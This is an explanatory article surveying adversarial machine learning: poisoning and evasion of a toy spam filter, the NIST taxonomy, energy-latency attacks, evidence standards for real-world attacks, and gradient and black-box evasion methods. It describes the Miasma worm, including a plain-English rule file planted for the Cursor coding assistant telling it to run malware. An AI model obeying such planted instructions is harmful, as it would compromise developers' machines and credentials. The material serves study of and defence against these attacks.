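# Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on machine learning systems, in research and in the real world

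## How machine learning systems are built and where they can be attacked

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face recognition systems, malware scanners and chatbots all depend on machine learning, which gives them a weakness that ordinary software lacks. Someone who can influence the examples, or study how the finished program responds, may be able to manipulate it without breaking into any computer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defenses against them. An attacker may change an input so that a trained system handles it wrongly (evasion), corrupt what the system learns (poisoning), or extract private information about the training data or the system itself (privacy attacks).

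By about 2004, researchers had shown that small changes of wording could get spam past a filter. Research on attacking machine learning is still often dated from 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool the best image classifiers. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) object to this later date in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research. Much of the current vocabulary comes from a report, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to the middle of 2024.

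### A spam filter, from first data to retraining

To build a spam filter, a company first collects emails and labels each one "spam" or "legitimate". The labels often come from users who press a button to report junk. A program then turns each email into numbers, such as how often each word appears.

The model is the formula that turns those numbers into a prediction, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the formula. A simple filter has one parameter, a weight, for each word, plus a constant b. It multiplies each word's count x by its weight w and adds everything up:

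s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

It then squeezes the score s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which lies between 0 and 1.

Training finds good parameters by reducing the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is −ln p when the message is spam and −ln(1 − p) when it is not, where p is the predicted probability of spam. This makes the loss large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident correct answer. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many messages.

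A toy spam filter uses only two words, with a starting weight of 1 for "prize", a starting weight of −1 for "meeting" and a constant of 0. One spam message in the training data contains "prize" once and "meeting" twice. Its score is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a spam probability of about 0.27 and a loss of about 1.31. For this model, the slope for each weight is (p − y) times the word's count, where p is the predicted spam probability and y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The slope is therefore −0.73 for "prize" and −1.46 for "meeting". With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "prize" rises to 1.07, the weight of "meeting" to −0.85 and the constant to 0.07. The filter now gives the same message a spam probability of about 0.36, which is an improvement but still too low to classify it as more likely spam than legitimate.

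Before release, the company tests the filter on labeled messages that it kept out of training and counts the mistakes. The filter then classifies new mail with its parameters fixed. Because both spam and legitimate mail change, the company periodically collects new labels and retrains the filter.

An attacker can exploit each of these steps. In the example, a single spam message that mentioned meetings slightly increased the weight the filter gives the word "meeting" as a sign of spam. A sender who posts thousands of such messages can push that weight up until the filter blocks real mail about meetings, and can try again each time the filter is retrained. This kind of attack is called poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues date the first one on spam classification to 2008.

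Once the filter is in use, the sender can change a message to get it past the filter, which is called evasion. With the starting weights, a message containing "prize" twice scores 2, a spam probability of 0.88. Adding "meeting" three times lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27, and the message still carries the same advertisement. The mathematics is the same as in training, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the message. Testing gives little protection, because the test messages come from the same mailboxes as the training messages. A low error rate on them doesn't show how well the filter works when a sender chooses words to get past it.

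Models often make more confident predictions on examples they trained on than on new ones. Someone who can submit messages and see the exact probabilities may therefore be able to guess whether a given private email was in the training data. Researchers call this attack membership inference.

### What changes with a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns by the same loop of prediction, loss and gradient. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The differences that matter for security are the scale of the data, the number of parties that handle the model, and what happens after release.

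Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses text from all over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could check. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and change what the next downloader receives. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of example answers written by people, and then on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, so that it becomes more helpful and refuses some harmful requests. Like pretraining, these stages take in contributions from many people. A different company often then adapts the model for its own product and inherits whatever the earlier stages put into it.

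A deployed model's input usually contains more than the user's question. The application puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question. Many applications also search a database or the web and add the documents they find to the input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In an agent, the application lets the model call tools, such as a browser or a command line, feeds the results back in, and repeats this until the task is finished.

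All of this text reaches the model in one stream. Nothing in the design reliably separates the instructions the model should follow from the documents it should only read, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' security problems to this. In a prompt injection attack, text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is indirect when the text arrives in material that the model reads, such as a web page. A spam filter can at worst misjudge a malicious email, but an agent that reads the email might carry out the instructions in it.

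### Stage, goal, access and knowledge

Researchers describe an attack precisely by stating a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues also specify whether the attack happens during training or deployment, and they treat predictive systems, such as the spam filter, separately from generative systems, such as chatbots.

They recognize three goals for both kinds. An availability violation makes the system unusable, as when the filter blocks so much real mail that its owner switches it off. An integrity violation makes the system give the outputs the attacker prefers. A privacy violation makes it leak information. Privacy has a broader meaning here than in everyday use, covering theft of the model's own parameters as well as exposure of people's records. Generative systems have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's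 restrictions so that the model helps with something it would otherwise refuse.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm, or the inputs at the time of use. The attacker may also have query access, which means they can submit inputs and see the outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction on the attacker's control over training labels. For example, a spammer writes messages that end up in the training data, but the recipients label them, so the spammer has to find an attack that works with correct labels. For generative systems, the list also includes control of resources, which are the documents and web pages that a model takes in while it runs.

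Attackers vary in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and uses the same interface as any customer. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

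The table shows where the main families of attack fit. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model learns in training and that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, later activates. Extraction means recovering either the content of training records or the model itself.

| Attack family | Stage | Goal | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input; query access for black-box versions |
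| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of some training data, with or without the labels |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Integrity; also privacy in generative systems | Control of training data and of later inputs, or of source code |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply of the model | Availability or integrity | Control of the parameters |
| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Any of the four | Query access |
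| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Control of material the model reads |
| Membership inference and training data extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Energy-latency | Deployment, sometimes training | Availability | Query access; control of training for planted versions |

The table lists attacks whether or not anyone has used them outside a laboratory. An attack can fit more than one row, as some of the hard-to-classify cases show.

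### Cases at the edge

A machine learning failure counts as an attack only if someone causes it deliberately. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign because low sun has washed out the camera image, the system has failed, but nobody has attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and Tekeste and colleagues set aside natural shifts in the data, such as a change of weather or scenery. It would be an attack if somebody put stickers on the sign to cause the same misreading. The car's output may be identical in both cases, and the same weakness in the model may lie behind both errors. An investigator therefore cannot establish that an attack took place from the accident record alone, and has to find the stickers or the person who put them there.

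Energy-latency attacks are harder to place because they increase the time, electricity or money needed to produce an answer, without necessarily making the answer wrong. The early version was the sponge example, an input designed to use as much computation as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the original sponge examples raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold on language-processing models that the attackers could inspect, and that a single input slowed a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds.

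*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in attacks that create extra work for a model. Some stage of the computation takes longer as more items reach it, and the attacker increases the number of items. An object detector, for example, proposes many candidate boxes around things in an image, then compares the boxes to remove duplicates. In the worst case the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times the boxes can mean a hundred times the work. A chatbot generates one token at a time, so an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as many steps. A conventional denial-of-service attack usually relies on a flood of traffic, but a latency attack can work with one well-formed request of ordinary size, which filters that count requests tend to let through.

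In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (often hidden from the user) before they answer. The researchers planted decoy puzzles in material that an application would retrieve. The models produced 46 times as many reasoning tokens on one standard set of questions, and 13 and 12 times as many on two others, but their answers still fitted the questions. Puzzles that are harder for humans did not always draw more tokens. Sudoku puzzles drew about 21,000 on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad drew about 9,000. Because the decoys arrive in retrieved text, this is indirect prompt injection as well as an energy-latency attack, so it belongs in both rows.

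How much harm follows is disputed. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on widely used serving software and flooded it with requests designed to produce endless answers. Even when those requests made up half to three quarters of the traffic, ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for the first token of their reply. Modern serving software admits a new request whenever any running one finishes, so a long answer occupies one slot while the others remain available for other requests. This is consistent with the results on decoy puzzles, where the attack harms whoever pays for the extra tokens, even if no other user waits longer.

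Wang and colleagues then caused delays in a different way. They filled the memory that all users' requests share, so that new requests had to queue, and added just enough load to make the scheduler keep evicting and restoring work in progress. The wait for a first token grew by factors of 75 to 742. The prompts still exploit a model's tendency to produce long outputs, but the weak point is now a memory manager, so the attack looks more like conventional denial of service. NIST's decision to count the attack as adversarial machine learning seems right when the extra work comes from the model's own computation, including when the attacker plants the behavior in advance. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few updates during training can make a model waste computation on every input it later receives. *Chatter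 Attack* (2026) suggests that business rivals and malicious customers might have a motive for such attacks, which is plausible, but it does not document anyone carrying one out.

The Miasma worm of June 2026 was a real attack that involved AI products but did little to attack AI itself. A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself. In the first wave, Microsoft (2026) found malicious code in 32 packages that Red Hat publishes on npm, a public library of JavaScript components. The code did not need a machine learning model. It ran when a developer installed a package, stole passwords and access keys, and used them to infect more packages.

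Days later the worm began writing itself directly into code repositories on GitHub, with settings that launched it through five developer tools. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, an analysis by a software security company, found those settings in 123 repositories. In the AI coding tools Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the worm used a feature that runs a command when a session starts. It also used a similar feature of the code editor VS Code, and a project's own test command. In these four cases the software ran the malware automatically, without a model deciding to run it. For Cursor, another AI coding tool, the attackers left a rule file in plain English telling the assistant to run the malware as part of setting up the project. That works only if the model complies, and it is indirect prompt injection by NIST's definition.

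Miasma was ordinary malware with one adversarial component, and SafeDep did not report how many machines it infected by that route. The figure of 73 repositories in The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) also needs care, because it counts the repositories that GitHub disabled. In TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, Microsoft said only that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated. Counting the whole episode as an attack on machine learning would inflate any tally of such attacks, including one meant to test NIST's statement that they are growing in sophistication and impact.

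The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is practical because the two kinds of attack need different remedies. A stolen password gives an attacker access to a server whether it runs a chatbot or a payroll system, and changing the password fixes the problem in both cases. A classifier that a few well-chosen words can fool has no comparable fix, because the widely used learning algorithms come with no proof of security and most defenses rely on trial and error.

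The distinction between conventional security breaches and attacks on machine learning is meant for classifying attacks, and it would be a mistake to plan defenses around it. The same report cites studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that owners should protect data, models, software, networks and storage together. One intrusion can easily involve both kinds of attack. If someone uses a stolen password to get into a company's servers and then alters the parameters of its spam filter, the break-in is a conventional security breach and the change to the filter is model poisoning.

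## What counts as an attack demonstrated outside the laboratory

Researchers and journalists call many attacks on machine learning "practical" or "real-world", but the evidence for this varies widely. Some attacks have only fooled a model that the researchers trained themselves, while others have fooled a company's live service or let criminals steal money. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025, MITRE began grading each technique in ATLAS by the evidence for it.

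### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels for attack techniques. A technique is feasible if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has worked on a realistic AI system, for example in a red team exercise, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE has since added a filter for these levels to ATLAS, which helps users tell emerging threats from mature ones.

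A technique is feasible if it exploits a weakness in at least one model under experimental conditions, which an outsider may never get in a working product. Tests on production systems, such as the study of Gmail's file-type model in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), come closer to showing whether an outsider could succeed. But testers may have the owner's help, or plenty of time with nobody trying to stop them, and their success doesn't show that anyone else wants to do the same. A technique is realized if at least one real attacker has used it, even if its use is rare or does almost no damage.

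MITRE applies the levels to techniques, not to individual attacks. Once a criminal has used a crude form of a technique, the whole technique counts as realized, including elaborate versions that exist only in papers. Judging the strength of evidence for a particular attack therefore requires grading that attack separately.

### Testers and adversaries

An attack can appear in ATLAS without having harmed anyone. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes new case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red team exercises. In one ATLAS record, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team that had the target model and its data used them to prepare misleading inputs offline, then fooled the production system. An outsider would first have had to obtain the model and the data.

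Some testers attack a system without the owner's consent but without malice. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that the email security company Proofpoint was attaching its model's scores to the emails it scanned. They collected enough scores to train a surrogate, a stand-in model they could use to work out how to get an email past the real filter. The researchers reported the flaw to Proofpoint, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* labels the case an exercise.

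In 2018, two fraudsters defeated the face recognition that protected a Chinese tax system. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that they turned photographs into lifelike moving faces and fed these to the software through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) puts the loss at $77 million. The attack took place in the real world, although its method was closer to brute force than to anything in the research literature.

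Raff and colleagues count an attack as real-world only if it happened outside academia, to an organization that did not want it, and with malicious intent. They reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real or practical. Six were researchers' experiments or flaws that outsiders found and reported. The other two were the tax fraud and Google's accusation that Microsoft had copied its search results. Microsoft denied the accusation, and the alleged copying would not have needed machine learning.

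They also left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. That exclusion suits a study of automated attacks, but it is a poor rule for grading evidence. Although their method was simple, Tay's users corrupted what a deployed system learned and embarrassed its owner.

### Changing the numbers and changing the object

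Many published attacks alter a list of numbers and never produce an object that someone could use. A malware detector reduces an app to a list of features, as the spam filter in the previous section did with emails, and its model classifies only the list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists, from the problem space, which contains the actual apps.

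The attack targeted DREBIN, a detector for Android malware that researchers often use as a test case. DREBIN represents an app as a list of ones and zeros, each showing whether the app contains a particular permission, web address or piece of code. It adds up the weights of the features it finds and classifies an app with a positive total as malware.

The attack is easy in feature space. If x is the app's list of features, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the score of x + δ negative by flipping the zeros with the most negative weights to ones. But in problem space the attacker needs a working program with those features, and no formula converts a feature list into a program. Any component added to the app also needs supporting code, which adds more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. The real app therefore has the features x +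 δ + η.

Suppose a malicious app has a score of 1.0. Adding a harmless-looking component with a weight of −1.2 would on its own lower the score to −0.2, and the app would pass. But the component works only with a library and a permission whose weights add up to 0.5, so the real app scores 0.3 and the detector still catches it.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on any attack in problem space. The attacker can make only certain kinds of change. The altered object must also keep its function (malware must still do harm), look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs. Digital photographs are much easier to attack than programs, because an attacker who controls the file can change every pixel independently.

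To meet these constraints, the researchers transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones and estimated the side effects in advance. They used a collection of about 170,000 apps and altered only malware that the detector had caught. Excluding apps on which the transplant software crashed, every altered app evaded both DREBIN and a version hardened against such attacks. Each app took minutes to make on average. The attacker had complete knowledge of a research classifier, so the result is strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but it does not demonstrate the attack against a commercial scanner.

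### What an outsider knows and can try

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the research community has been too lenient about attackers' assumptions. Reviewers expect a defense to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they accept attacks that begin with access few real attackers could get. Their main example is a 2023 attack on a model meant to detect improper access to hospital records, in which a doctor or nurse requests extra records to disguise the request for the one they want.

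The attacker in that paper can inspect the detection model, which hospital staff normally could not do. Even the attack that assumes only partial knowledge of the access log relies on about 30 percent of a week's entries, or some 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 requests. The comparison is rough because staff also see some of their colleagues' requests, but those could hardly make up the difference. An IT employee with the necessary access could simply bypass the detector.

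Attackers have just as little access to other targets. Carlini (2021), in *Attacks That Matter*, noted that an attacker facing a real malware detector has almost no chance to query it and knows neither its features nor its model. Network intrusion detectors are not built for outsiders to query either, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026).

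The best figures on access come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems about what outsiders could see and change. About a third (32.8 percent) let outsiders only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a quarter gave outsiders no access. Black-box evasion was possible for 34.6 percent of the sample, and white-box evasion for only 4.1 percent.

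The researchers then compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed.

| Queries | Published attacks that needed this many | Respondents who allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
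| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few respondents set a query limit in that range. The attacks would still work wherever queries are unlimited. Poisoning research also differed from practice. In 13 of the 16 papers in an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, but fewer than 11 percent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it.

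Even so, Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible against some respondents' systems. The survey supports the complaint that researchers assume too much, but it gives no reason to dismiss the attacks. Of the respondents, 48.1 percent fine-tuned models made by someone else, which gives an attacker a way in that doesn't require access to the company's own data.

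The answers date from the spring and summer of 2023, came mostly from Europe and North America, and rely on what respondents knew about their own systems. The researchers did not seek answers from people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The figures are therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots and agents, which routinely take in text from strangers. Access rules can also change quickly, and Grosse and colleagues warn against basing security assessments on settings a company can easily alter.

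### The rest of the system

A model usually works alongside other software, which can help either the attacker or the defender. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all of the model's parameters. But many weaknesses lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next had to process data it wasn't meant to handle. Testing one model in isolation can therefore make an attack look easier or harder than it is.

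Failed attempts also give a defender time to react. Eykholt and colleagues measured this on an image classifier hardened by training on adversarial examples. A white-box attack needed about 21 queries on average, and a black-box attack about 72. Most of these queries were nearly identical pictures sent in quick succession. Their monitor, which compared each new picture with the previous 50, stopped the white-box attack in 93 of 100 trials and the black-box attack in 87.

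The attackers could get around the monitor by sending harmless pictures between attempts. With more than 35 rounds of these, nearly every attack succeeded. But this takes extra queries, and the attacker has to guess how much query history the monitor checks. An attack tested against a system that never reacts may therefore still work against one that does, but it will need more queries than the published figure.

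An attack also has to be worth the effort compared with other ways of getting the same result. Raff and colleagues give the example of altering a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer. Anyone who can secretly change the scan could probably change the patient's written record with less effort. Similarly, malware authors can buy tools that scramble a program's contents instead of designing an adversarial example. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) want threat models to explicitly include the effort and money an attack requires.

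### Why worst-case tests are still needed

If few attackers can meet the assumptions in research papers, companies may be wasting money on models that resist them. Such robust models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues calculate when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model errs equally often on attacks and on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the break-even point is

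z = A × p

With 95 percent accuracy and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one, but the result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

When r is 100, the company could lose almost 48 percentage points before the robust model stopped being worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of training. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and they recommend robust models for likely targets such as banks and governments.

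Worst-case tests are also useful for finding out whether a defense works at all. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Several stopped standard attacks only by making the model's gradients useless to the attacker, and the researchers circumvented seven of the nine. Those defenses would have looked sound in tests with a weak attacker.

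Pierazzi and colleagues assume a fully informed attacker because a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. Such secrets can leak. For example, the face recognition company Clearview AI left source code and credentials on a badly configured server, which could have given an attacker everything needed for a white-box attack. When a company installs a model on customers' computers, attackers can also get the details by taking the software apart.

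Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on real objects can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints those objects impose. Proving that no such feature-space attack exists would therefore rule out attacks on real programs as well. But a successful feature-space attack doesn't prove that a real attack is possible, because it may describe a program that nobody can build. Worst-case attacks are good tests of defenses but weak evidence that anyone is in danger, and Eykholt and colleagues are right to object when a paper presents one as a realistic threat.

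### A checklist for grading a claimed attack

- **Attacker:** Find out who carried it out and whether the owner agreed. Only use by a real adversary in an actual incident makes it realized.
- **Target:** Check whether the attack worked on a research model, a surrogate, one deployed component or the complete service.
- **Object:** For programs, emails and other real objects, look for a working example and not just altered features.
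- **Access:** Compare the knowledge, data and queries used with what an outsider could actually obtain.
- **Response:** Check whether the defender could notice failed attempts and block the attacker.
- **Cost:** Look for an easier way to the same result, such as a stolen password.
- **Cause:** Confirm that the harm came from manipulating the model and not from an ordinary break-in.

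## Evasion: how inputs that fool a model are found

The spammer in the earlier example got past the filter by adding the word "meeting" three times, a change that a person could find by hand. An image contains thousands of numbers, so researchers let a computer do the searching. They state the attack as an optimization problem. For an input x with correct label y, and a model with fixed parameters θ, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss the most without exceeding a budget ε:

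maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the model misclassifies x + δ but a person would still label it y, then x + δ is an adversarial example. The double bars denote a measure of size. The most common choice, the L∞ norm, limits how much any single number may change but lets all of them change at once. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L0 norm counts the altered pixels. These norms approximate what a person would notice, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

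### Why many small changes add up

In a linear classifier with 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker can raise every feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every other feature by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they raise it by 1.0. A score of −0.5 becomes 0.5, and the probability goes from 0.38 to 0.62. If the features are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, each pixel changes by less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which is very hard to see.

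*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a general rule for how far small changes to an input can move a model's score. If the input has n features, the weights have an average size of m, and each feature can change by up to ε, the score can move by ε × m × n. The possible effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each feature's change stays the same. For example, if ε × m is 0.001, the score can move by 100 when there are 100,000 features.

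The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If the attacker moved each of the 1,000 features up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03. A model that classifies noisy inputs correctly can therefore still be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise as large as the changes the attacker was allowed to make, and those networks still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial images, compared with 89 percent for a network trained without noise.

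### From one step to many

A deep neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input does the same job close to x. It gives the direction in which to move each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

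For a two-class linear model, this is the best possible attack under an L∞ limit. It also worked well on neural networks. With a limit of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9 percent of test images. Changes of that size are easy to see, though people can still read the digits.

The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, so the method's one large step may land where the slope is different. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the budget, compute the gradient, take a small step and move any pixel that has gone over the budget back to the limit. They then repeat the process from the new point. With a budget of 0.03, a pixel that was 0.500 in the original image may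 end anywhere from 0.470 to 0.530, so a step to 0.535 is cut back to 0.530.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. One hardened classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, was 56.1 percent accurate under the one-step attack and 45.8 percent accurate under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that there might be rare inputs with much higher losses that such attacks would not find.

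Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Their attack doesn't fix a budget and maximize the loss. It looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a particular wrong class t. In its L2 version, it minimizes

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ, −κ)

Z is the logits, the raw class scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. If the target class has a logit of 3 and the leading class has 5, f is 2. It reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target leads by that margin. A search over the constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and a change of variables keeps every pixel within the valid range.

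Using logits was important because a very confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, so an attack based on those probabilities gets almost no guidance at first. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible versions of f and found that the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst. They then attacked defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. That defense had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

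### Competing explanations

The arithmetic of small changes shows how an attack can work, but not why networks respond to patterns that people cannot see. It also assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks that are exactly linear within separate regions of the input space. An image and its adversarial version usually lay in different regions, and the networks behaved less linearly along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity between the two images, but the network's output can still change almost linearly along a path that crosses many regions if the slope changes little each time. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit in their own networks rose almost linearly between the original image and the altered one.

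In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the invisible patterns are real evidence about the class. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns useful features whether or not they are robust.

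In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabeled it with that class. A picture that still obviously showed a dog might now be labeled "cat", so to a person the whole dataset looked mislabeled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3 percent of ordinary, correctly labeled test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a harsher version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7 percent. The small alterations must have carried information that also helps classify ordinary images.

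Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent, but they also found adversarial examples that the theory does not cover. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting parameters. If an alteration changes a genuine feature of the data, it should affect the other four too. At a budget of 3/255 per color value, about 40 percent of the successful attacks on a standard network hardly affected the others, compared with only 0.2 percent at 8/255. The researchers also deliberately made alterations that fooled one network but not the others. A new network trained on these scored 11.3 percent, roughly the same as guessing. These examples appear to exploit quirks of one set of parameters, and they matter most when the attacker's budget is very small.

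A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so a change to one feature also affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that this interference might be the primary cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues more cautiously that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. The two accounts may well be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the robust features were known in advance. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer features to share the network's dimensions.

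### Attacks without access to the model

All of these methods need gradients, and an outsider who can only submit inputs cannot compute them. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient instead. They raise one feature by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses:

slope for feature i ≈ [L(x with feature i raised by h) − L(x with feature i lowered by h)] / 2h

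Estimating a gradient one feature at a time takes two queries per feature. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, so a single gradient would take 6,144 queries. Practical attacks need fewer queries because they test random directions that change many pixels at once, or use earlier answers to choose the next query.

When a system returns only a label, the attacker can start with an image that the model already places in the wrong class and move it toward the original until any further movement would change the label back. The image is then at the decision boundary, the border between two classes. From there, the Boundary Attack takes small random steps and keeps only those that bring the image closer to the original while leaving it in the wrong class. A later method, HopSkipJump, saves queries by trying many tiny changes around a boundary point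 and using the resulting labels, which show the side of the border each change falls on, to estimate the border's orientation.

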